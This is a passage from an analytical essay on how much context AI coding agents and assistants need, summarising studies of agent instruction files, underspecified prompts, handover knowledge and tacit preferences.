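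The NNSA disputes part of this history. In a statement that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denies ever losing the recipe. It attributes the difficulties to starting any complex production from scratch, though it concedes that losing experienced staff made this harder. Both accounts can be true, because a recipe can survive but omit something essential, in which case people who follow it carefully will still fail.

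The $69 million overstates the cost of the missing knowledge because, like most turnover costs, it includes other things. GAO blames the late opening of the new plant for much of the delay. It is also unclear whether better handovers in the 1980s would have helped much. Long written accounts from every retiring worker would have given the agency many useful details that it instead had to rediscover, but nothing about the impurity. More practice might have revealed it. When the agency did use the pilot plant, it learned that certain techniques significantly affected the product's quality.

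### Three kinds of missing information

A successor can lack three kinds of knowledge. The first is recorded facts, such as a patient's medication, which survive as long as the successor has the document. The second is overlooked facts, which the insider could have written in a sentence but didn't think to. The third is knowledge that nobody can state, including physical skill and dependencies that the insider has never noticed.

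| What the successor lacks | Case | In the sales office | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts | Medication on the printed sheet | The financial year ends in January | Read the document |
| Overlooked facts | The length of the capacitor lead | The commissions must stay out of the report | Ask an insider, or watch one work |
| Knowledge nobody can state | The impurity in Fogbank | What makes a first page persuasive to the manager's boss | Practise, and compare the result with a good example |

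Collins divides what laboratories pass on in person more finely, into five types, which fit this scheme fairly well. One type is details that people could have recorded but held back or had no room for in a journal. Another, which he calls mismatched salience, consists of overlooked facts, which the expert doesn't realise the learner needs and the learner doesn't know to ask about. The other three are things people can point to but not describe, habits whose importance neither person recognises, and abilities, like speaking grammatically, that people have without knowing how they do it.

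Knowledge that nobody can state at first can later be written down. Once investigators understood what the impurity did, the plant could specify the right amount and check for it. Collins expects the same to happen to much unrecognised knowledge as a science matures. A principal may similarly discover a preference when they reject a draft and have to explain why. Some preferences probably never become explicit, and researchers have tried to measure how many.

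Overlooked facts are probably the largest problem in an ordinary briefing, and experience with a task may make the problem worse, because people stop noticing what they always do. People also tend to warn about trouble they have already seen. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, 30 participants handed over simulated patients. For a patient with a fever and low blood sodium, 84 percent did not mention any likely complication. Participants mentioned complications more often when the patient had already had one or seemed unstable. Similarly, an insider who has never seen anyone open the commissions file may not think to tell an AI not to open it.

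### What the length of a document can measure

A handover's length can at best reflect how many facts were recorded, because overlooked facts and knowledge nobody can state don't make it longer. A two-page handover might mean that the job needs little context, or that its author has forgotten how much there is to know. In the second case length is misleading, since the more the author overlooks, the shorter the handover and the less context the job appears to need.

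Even for recorded facts, the number of words depends on the author's habits and the intended reader. A handover for a new graduate may include pages on common tools, such as DVC, that an AI agent already knows. Likewise, a long instruction file that developers write for a coding agent may contain much that the agent could have guessed or looked up.

Handover length has one advantage over onboarding time and turnover cost because it can vary with the task. If the departing analyst wrote three pages about the quarterly report and one line about converting the spreadsheet, the difference would probably reflect how much context each task needs, because the same person wrote both for the same reader. Comparisons between documents by different authors are much less reliable. None of these studies gave the handovers to an AI system, so they can't show whether agents fail more often on tasks with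 longer handovers.

A trial run would be more informative than a word count. The manager could give the document to a capable outsider, ask for the report, and note every question and mistake. The questions would reveal overlooked facts that the outsider knew to ask about, and mistakes, such as using the wrong data source, would reveal others. To detect missing prohibitions, the manager would also have to check how the outsider did the work.

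## Instruction files written for coding agents

A coding agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one, so developers write handover documents for it, which are text files with names such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md stored alongside the project's code. The agent's harness (the software around the model that manages its tools and memory) loads these files at the start of every session. They are much easier to study than a hospital handover because researchers can count the words, delete the file, rerun the same model on the same task and see what changes.

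### How long the files are and how they grow

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories. The median length was 535 words for GitHub Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and 335.5 for OpenAI's Codex. Individual files varied widely, from 21 lines in three sections for one Python library to 329 lines in 74 sections for another project.

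Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues think instruction files differ in length between tools more because of each tool's conventions than because of the difficulty of the work. The Codex repositories had the shortest files, even though the code that agents wrote in them was slightly more complex than in the others. If conventions do matter more, file length is a less reliable proxy for how much context an agent needs.

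In a sample of 332 files, 76 percent covered testing, 71 percent covered coding details such as style, and 68 percent covered the structure of the software. Most of this information would fill situation gaps. Only 15 percent of the files covered security, although developers may put prohibitions under other headings.

The files tend to grow because developers add text more readily than they remove it. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for all three tools. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked almost 250,000 individual instructions in 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life, and the median file ended with 39. Two thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in wholesale rewrites, after which the files grew back faster than before.

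Chakrabarti's explanation is that anyone can add an instruction, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there. The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. If developers were mainly removing outdated instructions, they should have been more likely to delete the older ones. A long file may therefore be a sign that its maintainers have forgotten why the instructions are there, rather than that the project needs a lot of context.

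Not all instruction files grow. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that in private company repositories, developers never modified 73.8 percent of AI configuration files after first committing them. Some of those files are probably out of date.

Projects with several instruction files can also give agents conflicting instructions. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections and found different guidance in 16.1 percent. In Dawarich, a location-history app, AGENTS.md specified Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md required Biome. An agent may read only one of the two files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default ignores AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md in the working directory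 or a directory above it.

### Success and cost with and without a file

The main controlled trial is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, CTXBench, contains 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. The files averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003. Each model attempted every task once with no file, once with a model-written file, and once with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if its code passed all the tests. The table shows success rates and the average cost per task.

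| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $1.33 | 70.3%, $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 68.1%, $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, $0.18 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 55.8%, $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, $0.13 | 47.1%, $0.15 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Success was about 4 points higher with them than with model-written files (p = 0.04). Developers' files raised cost by an average of 19 percent, and model-written files raised it by 23 percent. A further 300 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, whose well-known projects had no developer-written files. On those tasks, average success was 48.8 percent without model-written files and 48.3 percent with them, and the files raised cost by 20 percent.

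The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost. But the code overviews in many files didn't help agents reach the relevant parts sooner.

Much of the text in the model-written files repeated what the agent could find for itself. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documentation, the model-written files raised success by 2.7 percent on average and did better than the developers' files. So the same text can be useful or redundant, depending on what else the repository documents.

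The trial probably understates the value of context in general, because the requests already contained most of it. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, so a model rewrote them into detailed descriptions averaging 212 words, with exact specifications for new features. This closed most goal gaps before the agent started. When the researchers rewrote the SWE-bench requests in the same way, success rates without an instruction file rose from 57.0 to 70.8 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 30.3 to 46.9 percent for Qwen3. The model that rewrote the requests had seen the correct solution and may have included some hints despite instructions not to reveal it. Still, these gains are several times larger than any average gain from an instruction file, which suggests that most of the context the agents lacked was specific to the task.

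### Why another trial found savings

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) fell by 17 percent.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code was correct, so their result doesn't show whether the file affected success rates. They also measured time and tokens, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues measured cost. An agent reads far more than it writes, and the median total number of tokens in Lulla's trial was 1 percent higher with the file, although the mean was 10 percent lower. Lulla's sample was also narrower, with only changes of up to 100 lines and only files that described the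 project, its structure and its conventions.

In a third trial, reported in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Including a project's instruction file in the prompt hardly changed the success rate, which went from 53.3 to 55.6 percent for Claude and from 58.8 to 56.9 percent for GPT-5.5. But one project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This result comes from only five tasks, and GPT-5.5 showed no saving. Still, it is plausible that a file saves time when it contains a fact that is slow to discover, and adds time when it requires work the agent would otherwise skip.

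Khatri also examined the attempts that failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge. In one, the agent refreshed a login token only after a request had failed, while the correct solution refreshed it in advance. Khatri calls this a poor design choice. It could also be a goal gap, if the maintainers wanted the token refreshed in advance and the task description didn't make that clear. Either way, a general file about the project would be unlikely to contain the answer.

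Guidance helps much more when the model's general knowledge is wrong. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Luna wrote proofs about programs, with or without a kit of guidance. Under the programming language's ordinary rules, the kit raised the share of accepted attempts from 86 to 90 percent. In two versions with altered rules, where the model couldn't rely on what it had learned in training, the kit raised the share from 73 to 88 percent and from 59 to 74 percent.

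Tests of correctness may also miss benefits that maintainers care about. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at open-source projects that adopted coding agents and had not used other AI coding tools before. Code complexity rose by 53 percent in projects without AI configuration files and by 27 percent in projects with them. The files were not assigned at random, so the difference may simply be because more careful teams are more likely to have them.

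### A project with one line of context for every four of code

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a project with far more written context than most. Vasilopoulos, a chemist by background, used Claude Code to write a multiplayer simulation over 70 days of part-time work. The finished project had 108,256 lines of code and about 26,200 lines of material for the agents.

| Material | Lines | Share of code |
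|---|---|---|
| Main file, loaded in every session | 660 | 0.6% |
| Instructions for 19 specialised agents | 9,300 | 8.6% |
| 34 reference documents, plus the search program | 16,250 | 15.0% |
| Total | 26,200 | 24.2% |

The 24.2 percent ratio depends heavily on what is counted. About 1,600 of the lines are the program that searches the documents, and without them the ratio is 22.7 percent. The main file alone comes to 0.6 percent. Parts of the agents' instructions also deliberately repeat the reference documents. Vasilopoulos warns against treating 24.2 percent as a target, since a networked simulation needs more documentation than many other programs.

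How the material grew is more informative than its final size. The project began with a single file of about 100 lines. Vasilopoulos generally added a specialised agent after the existing ones kept failing in some area, or after having to explain the same thing repeatedly. For example, the first version of the in-game shop lost messages when the network was unreliable, and fixing it took several rounds of manual correction. Vasilopoulos then recorded the lessons in a 126-line document, and the next networked menu handled unreliable connections correctly on the first attempt.

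This method selects for context that the agents have shown they lack, so it should produce less redundant text than writing everything down in advance. Vasilopoulos still spent one to two hours a week maintaining the documents, or roughly 10 to 20 hours over the project. On at least two occasions, an outdated document led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The project had no comparison without the documents, so there is no way to tell how many of the 26,200 lines were necessary.

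### Following many instructions at once

Models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows, so a principal who writes down everything, including redundant text, risks making the agent less reliable. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who asked 20 models to write text that included between 10 and 500 specified words. The strongest models complied at a steady rate up to a certain number of words, then compliance fell more sharply. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), a benchmark that checks each instruction by program, adds instructions to otherwise unchanged tasks, so harder tasks can't explain such a decline in its results.

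An agent that rarely misses any one instruction can still often fail to follow a whole file. If it follows each instruction 98 percent of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all of 10 instructions 82 percent of the time, but all 39 instructions in the median file only 45 percent of the time.

Real instruction files are probably more forgiving than this. A rule about database changes can't do harm in a task that doesn't touch the database. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relation between a file's length and success or cost. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites experiments by McMillan that found only limited differences between long and short files, though compliance declined as sessions went on. Chakrabarti considers 39 instructions well past the point where compliance starts to fall, but that point varies between models and is presumably higher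 for newer ones. People commonly advise keeping CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines, but according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), no controlled comparison had validated that advice.

Which instructions a file contains seems to matter more than how many. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote programs to check whether 6,541 real changes by coding agents complied with the projects' instruction files. The agents complied more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they essentially never followed. Instructions that agents never follow make the file longer without giving them usable context.

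A publicly available set of generic coding rules also did not improve the success rate in an experiment in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The rate was about 50 percent with or without the rules, but the code was longer with them.

A long document may also contain rules that are new to the model. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn from such material, with 1,899 tasks that depend on 500 supplied texts, including unfamiliar rule systems and procedures. When it launched in February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks. Models rarely failed because information was missing. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 percent of the points that graders checked to the task or the supplied text. It also tested twelve methods of helping models use the texts, and none did much better than putting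 the whole text in the prompt.

The score is low partly because each task has about 17 points to check. If a solution has to satisfy all of them, a model that gets 92 percent of the points right would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-5.1. In Ask2Decide, GPT-6.1 Sol made nearly optimal plans once it had the hidden facts, so current models can use supplied information well in at least some settings.

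### The shortest sufficient file

The length of the shortest file that works just as well would be a better measure than the length of the existing one. To find it, the principal would start with a complete briefing, cut whatever the agent can guess, look up or do without, and stop when further cuts lower the success rate. In the sales office, three pages about the quarterly report might shrink to six sentences about the ledger, the financial year, the merged regions, the first page, the commissions and the sign-off.

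Chakrabarti gives a formal version, the "minimum cover". If S(D) is the expected share of requirements that the agent meets with a set of instructions D, the minimum cover is

D* = the smallest D for which S(D) is as high as possible

Chakrabarti measured something close to this for short writing tasks whose requirements a program can check. The original prompts had an average of 2.2 instructions, and the model met 85.6 percent of the requirements. Removing instructions that made no difference left an average of 1.8, and the model met 85.4 percent. With no instructions, it met 22.2 percent.

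Nobody appears to have found the shortest sufficient file for a real project. The closest attempt is Chakrabarti's small test on 11 real instruction files, in which AI judges scored how well an agent met the projects' requirements. The agent scored 42.1 percent with the original files, which averaged 111 instructions. It scored 37.5 percent when the maintainers rewrote the files with 27 instructions, and 44.2 percent when an AI with notes on why each instruction was there cut the originals to 92. The shortest sufficient version of these files therefore probably has fewer than 92 instructions, but the test doesn't show how many fewer.

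Gloaguen and colleagues also removed whole topics from model-written files and reran GPT-5.2. None of the cuts changed the success rate significantly. Removing the overviews lowered it from 68.1 to 62.3 percent on CTXBench, but 138 tasks are too few to tell whether the removal caused that drop or it was chance.

An exact answer is impractical for most files because instructions can overlap. If two instructions prevent the same mistake, removing either one alone seems harmless, even though removing both would allow the mistake. To rule this out, a researcher would have to test every combination of instructions, and a file with 39 instructions has about 550 billion of them. A principal could instead cut the file in stages, removing related instructions together, and stop when results get worse.

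Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two versions requires 120 to 200 tasks. With 200 tasks and three attempts per task for each version, the comparison would cost about $1,560 at $1.30 per attempt. That may be worthwhile for a company that runs agents all day, but few projects have 200 suitable tasks with reliable tests.

The result would also apply only to one model, one set of tasks and the documentation available at the time. A newer model might need less context, and the same model would need more if the project deleted its other documentation.

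Rules against rare but serious harm need separate treatment. If none of the test tasks gives the agent a reason to open the commissions file, deleting the rule against opening it will not lower the success rate, so the rule will look redundant. Chakrabarti recommends excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning for a similar reason. A principal could keep such rules regardless of the results or add test tasks that give the agent a reason to break them.

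## Prompts with requirements left out

Cutting an instruction file until results get worse directly measures how much context an AI needs, unlike proxies such as onboarding time or word count. Experimenters can do the same with a single request. They start with a task that states everything the principal wants, remove some of those requirements, and record how much worse the results become.

### What removing a piece measures

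The value of one piece of information i is the quality that the agent loses without it:

value of i = E[quality | full briefing] − E[quality | full briefing without i]

Suppose the sales manager has an agent write the quarterly report 20 times with a complete briefing, then 20 times with each of three sentences removed. The results might look like this:

| Briefing | Acceptable reports out of 20 | Value of the missing sentence |
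|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18 | – |
| Without the choice of ledger | 6 | 0.60 |
| Without the rule on commissions | 13 | 0.25 |
| Without the end of the financial year | 17 | 0.05 |

Getting the financial year wrong would ruin the report, but the agent can usually work it out from an old report, so stating it adds little. (A difference of one report in 20 could also be due to chance.) Onboarding time can't be used to tell whether the agent needs to be given a fact or can work it out, because a newcomer has to learn the financial year either way.

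Overlapping sentences can hide the value of a piece of context, just as overlapping instructions do in a file. An experimenter can reduce this problem by removing several pieces at once, in many combinations, and comparing the runs that had a given piece with those that lacked it. This averages the piece's value over many incomplete briefings, which are closer to what people write.

Whoever scores the results needs the full prompt, even when the agent doesn't get it. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) added context to vague questions instead of removing it from detailed ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Llama 3.1 405B in 66 percent of comparisons when neither the models nor the judges had the context, 71 percent when only the judges had it, and 75 percent when both did. Five of the nine percentage points gained therefore came from giving the judges context.

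An experimenter can only remove what somebody wrote down. Facts that the principal overlooked are missing even from the "complete" briefing, so the measured loss probably understates what the agent lacks.

### Sixty requirements, half of them unstated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough experiment of this kind in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They studied three tasks that a company might build into a product: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they used a model to extract possible requirements from prompts that developers had published, propose others based on what could go wrong, and identify the rest from mistakes in smaller models' output. Three people then picked the requirements they considered important, which left 20 per task.

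The researchers arranged the 20 requirements in a circle and had each prompt state a different run of 10, so every requirement appeared in half the prompts. A program or a language model checked each output against all 20 requirements, stated or not. People who rechecked a sample of the model's verdicts agreed with 95.6 percent of them.

In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met a requirement at least 98 percent of the time even though the prompt left it out. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percent on average, but the worst drop was 93.1 percent, so the average is a poor guide to any particular requirement.

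Models reliably guessed 70.7 percent of unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 percent of conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather where it matters. Format follows conventions that are common in training data, while a conditional requirement depends on the principal having thought of a particular situation, like the sales office's rule about merged regions.

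Models also guessed 65.2 percent of the requirements taken from developers' own prompts, so much of what developers write down is apparently redundant. Gloaguen and colleagues found similar redundancy in model-written instruction files. This redundancy is another reason to distrust a document's length as a measure of missing context.

Models were less reliable at guessing unstated requirements than at following stated ones, even when they could guess correctly. When the wording of the rest of the prompt changed, compliance with unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as compliance with stated ones. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, compliance dropped by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update to GPT-4o in 2024, the model was 48 percent less likely to write text that is easy to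 skim, unless the prompt asked for it. A principal who leaves out a requirement because the agent already meets it may have to state it after the next update.

The principal may not notice for a long time. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs someone must read to discover an unstated requirement:

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r · v · n)

Here s is the desired chance of discovering the missing requirement, r is the share of outputs where the requirement matters, v is how often the model violates it in those outputs, and n is the chance that the reader notices a violation. If a requirement matters in one output out of five, the model violates it half the time, and the reader always notices, the reader needs 29 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of discovering it, which would take more than seven years for a quarterly report.

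*Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* treats repeated prompting in a widely used code editor as a sign that developers are struggling to say what they want. The researchers sorted the unsatisfactory requests into five kinds of underspecification and built a tool that infers the missing context. It improved the correctness of edits by 27 percent without further input from the developer, so the tool could recover some of what the requests left out.

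### Stating all the requirements

Yang and colleagues also tested stating every requirement as a remedy, and found that models met them less reliably when a prompt contained many. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7 percent of the time. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3.

Compliance fell by more than 5 percent for about three eighths of the requirements, in some cases because they conflicted with others. A product description that is easy to skim, for example, may have to break other formatting rules. But GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3 percent without any obvious conflict. The models tested are from 2024. Newer ones can presumably follow more instructions at once, but the trade-off probably appears at some higher number of instructions.

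Rewording the prompts did not consistently reduce the loss. Yang and colleagues ran the 19-requirement prompts through two existing tools that rewrite prompts automatically, then tested the results with Llama 3.3. OpenAI's tool made the travel prompts four times as long, but compliance stayed about the same.

They then built two optimisers that score each candidate prompt against the whole list of requirements. One, which rewrites the prompt, raised average compliance by 5.8 percentage points. The other, which only chooses which requirements to include, raised it by 3.8 points and made the prompts more than 40 percent shorter. The paper's headline figure of 4.8 points is the average of the two gains.

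The second optimiser is a practical version of the search for the shortest sufficient file. Twenty requirements have about a million possible subsets, so it uses the results of earlier trials to choose promising ones. It tried only nine prompts. Most of its gain came from product descriptions, where compliance rose from 83.5 to 92.2 percent. For travel advice, compliance rose by less than one point.

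Average compliance gives every requirement equal weight, though a principal rarely considers them equally important. An optimiser that dropped the rule on commissions to make room for two rules about headings would score higher on this measure. Weighting each requirement by the harm of breaking it would fix this.

### Ignored instructions and missing ones

A report that includes the commissions looks the same whether the agent ignored a rule against including them or never received one. Adding the rule fixes the problem only if the rule was missing. If the agent ignored it, the principal has to cut other instructions, make the rule more prominent, or enforce it some other way, such as by locking the file.

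One bad report can't show which failure occurred, because an agent that received the rule might have made the same mistake. Comparing repeated runs with and without the rule can show the difference. The table gives three possible results for 100 reports in each condition.

| Reports without commissions, rule stated | Reports without commissions, rule removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 60 | The agent needs the rule and follows it |
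| 62 | 60 | The agent ignores the rule |
| 97 | 96 | The agent would have guessed the rule |

In the first row, removing the rule causes 37 more failures, which are due to missing context. The three failures that occur even with the rule in place are ignored instructions. In the second row, nearly all the failures would occur with or without the rule.

Running the agent again with the rule as its only instruction can show why it ignores the rule. If compliance rises, the other instructions were crowding the rule out. If compliance stays low, the agent can't follow the rule or doesn't understand it. Judging by Yang and colleagues' figure of 98.7 percent, models could follow nearly all of the 60 requirements when each stood alone, so most of the later losses probably came from crowding or conflict.

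In a benchmark, a failure caused by missing requirements can look like a lack of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that many tasks in the original SWE-bench allowed several valid interpretations, while the tests accepted only one. A model that chose another one failed the task, and this lowered its score for coding ability.

The distinction also affects how to test a proxy. Onboarding time or turnover cost could at best predict failures from missing context. An agent's total failures also include ignored instructions, so comparing a proxy with that total could make a useful proxy look worthless. A fair test would compare the proxy with the difference between the two columns in the table.

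### Professional tasks with shorter prompts

Yang and colleagues' tasks were small enough for a program or a model to check. Professional work is harder to score, and the closest thing to a removal experiment on it is in OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Each task is a request, often with reference files, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's without being told which is which.

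The researchers shortened the prompts to an average of 42 percent of their original length by removing details about where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that it struggled in particular to work out the context. They used an earlier set of tasks for this experiment, so the win rates aren't comparable with the benchmark's main results.

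The location of the data was a situation gap that GPT-5 could have closed itself, since it still had the files. It did worse anyway, which suggests that an agent with access to records may not find what it needs in them. The missing formatting details were a goal gap, and the files may not have contained them. The researchers removed all three kinds of detail together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They also appear not to have tested constraint gaps, because none of the three was a prohibition or a need for approval.

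Even the short prompts were probably more complete than an ordinary request from a colleague. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. A reviewer from the same occupation also had to confirm that a professional could complete each task with the information provided, and graders later rated 89 percent of the tasks as well specified. GDPval scores, like METR's time horizons, therefore measure performance on work for which the principal has already supplied the context. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write, a step the benchmark leaves out.

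Models still failed when given the complete prompts. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost to the human professional most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until the researchers told it to avoid certain characters and look at each page before submitting. The prompt with these added instructions raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

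No principal would think to tell a human professional that a finished document shouldn't contain black squares. Measures based on human newcomers can't include such instructions, because human newcomers don't need them. Onboarding time therefore probably overstates how much an agent has to learn about common tools, but it can also miss instructions that only an agent needs. The second error should shrink as models improve, because the missing knowledge is the same in every workplace and a developer can train it into a model once.

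### Ten matching answers to a vague request

An agent that could tell when a request was incomplete could ask about it, or at least warn the principal. A common way to check for this is to have the model attempt the task several times and compare the results. If the attempts differ, the request probably allows more than one reading.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether vague requests produce differing answers. They gave three models short programming tasks, both in the original wording and in versions that other researchers had deliberately made vague. They ran the resulting programs on the same test inputs and grouped those that behaved identically. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a task on a single attempt.

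| Set of tasks | Change to the description | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Made ambiguous | 79.7% | 44.0% |
| MBPP | Requirements removed | 79.7% | 39.1% |
| MBPP | Made contradictory | 79.7% | 12.9% |
| HumanEval | Made underspecified | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Made underspecified | 30.8% | 28.5% |

The losses were much smaller on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Their task descriptions include example inputs with the correct outputs, and Richter and Papadakis think these examples partly made up for the vaguer text. A principal who finds a requirement hard to describe may do better to attach an example.

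On 50 to 73 percent of the vague MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of vagueness, all ten programs a model wrote behaved the same way. Sometimes their shared interpretation was correct, but all ten programs were wrong on 23 to 55 percent of the vague tasks, compared with 10 to 11 percent of the tasks in their original wording.

One task was vague as originally written. It asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude returned the largest number of any kind every time, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. Claude's reading is sensible, and many human programmers would probably have chosen it. Claude's answers agreed with each other because this reading is more conventional than the author's.

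Agreement between a model's repeated attempts is generally a poor guide to whether context is missing, because it shows how certain the model is, and that certainty comes from what is usual elsewhere. Unstated context matters most when a workplace departs from what is usual. If most companies take their sales figures from the dashboard, an agent might use the dashboard ten times out of ten, even in an office where the dashboard still counts cancelled orders. An agent that uses its own beliefs to calculate the value of asking a question has the same weakness. If it is certain that "the usual data" means the dashboard, it will put the value of asking at zero.

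Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1 mini asked a question whenever its attempts differed, and a second model, which knew the intended result, answered. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, still far below the 75.8 percent it achieved with the original descriptions. Across the five sets of vague tasks, it gave a wrong answer without asking anything in 11 to 50 percent of cases. Its questions came from differences between its attempts, so if two programs shared a basic misunderstanding and differed only in how they handled an empty list, it would ask about the empty list.

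More attempts help a little. After ten identical answers, the chance that the next one will differ could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Getting that limit below 1 percent takes about 300 identical answers, which would raise the cost of running the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude from $13 to more than $391. Even then, the principal would only know that the model is consistent.

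The tasks were small Python functions, and the added vagueness was artificial, so the exact rates may not carry over to office work. But a few clear cases are enough to show that agreement isn't evidence of understanding, and the original MBPP already contains some. Other benchmarks, including AM-Bench, test whether agents notice gaps on longer tasks.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

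All of these experiments remove statements, so they can't measure the value of what a principal can't state. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much of people's preferences they can't state. They collected 317 million real judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as which research papers won prizes, which code changes maintainers accepted and which short stories readers voted for. From these they made 42 prediction tasks in seven fields.

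For each task, they compared three ways of predicting which texts people would prefer:

1. Programs check features such as whether the code passes its tests. What they can predict is the verifiable part.
2. Written criteria, such as "every step of the proof follows from the last", go to a language model, which scores each text. The extra accuracy from adding these to the programs is articulable but not verifiable.
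3. A model trains directly on the texts and people's decisions about them, along with the scores from the other two methods. Whatever extra it predicts is the part that the criteria failed to capture.

The accuracy measure, called AUC, is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that people can put into words is

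articulable share = (AUC of programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of trained model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories on Reddit, programs and criteria reached 0.665 and the trained model reached 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each score gives an articulable share of 0.165 / 0.292, or 57 percent.

By field, the share was at least 85 percent in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Individual tasks varied more, and up to 28 percent was left over for some programming tasks. Programs alone accounted for 13 to 80 percent. What readers liked in jokes was easier to put into words than Spangher and colleagues had expected. Criteria such as misdirection covered about 85 percent of what was predictable from readers' votes.

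The researchers may not have found the right criteria, so they estimated what they had missed with capture–recapture, a technique ecologists use to count animals. If a new round of searching mostly turns up criteria that earlier rounds already found, few are left to find. They also improved the wording of the criteria and estimated the effect of a better judge, but none of these steps closed the gap.

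A principal could use a simple version of capture–recapture to estimate how many facts have been overlooked. If one colleague lists 12 things an outsider would need to know about the sales report, another lists 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two lists contain 14 different items, so about one is missing. The estimate will be too low if insiders tend to overlook the same things, as they probably do.

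The trained model raises the opposite concern, because it may have learned cues unrelated to quality, such as a story's posting time. Correcting for these lowers its score for the Reddit stories towards 0.73. Using that figure raises the articulable share from 57 to 72 percent, so the shares are rough estimates.

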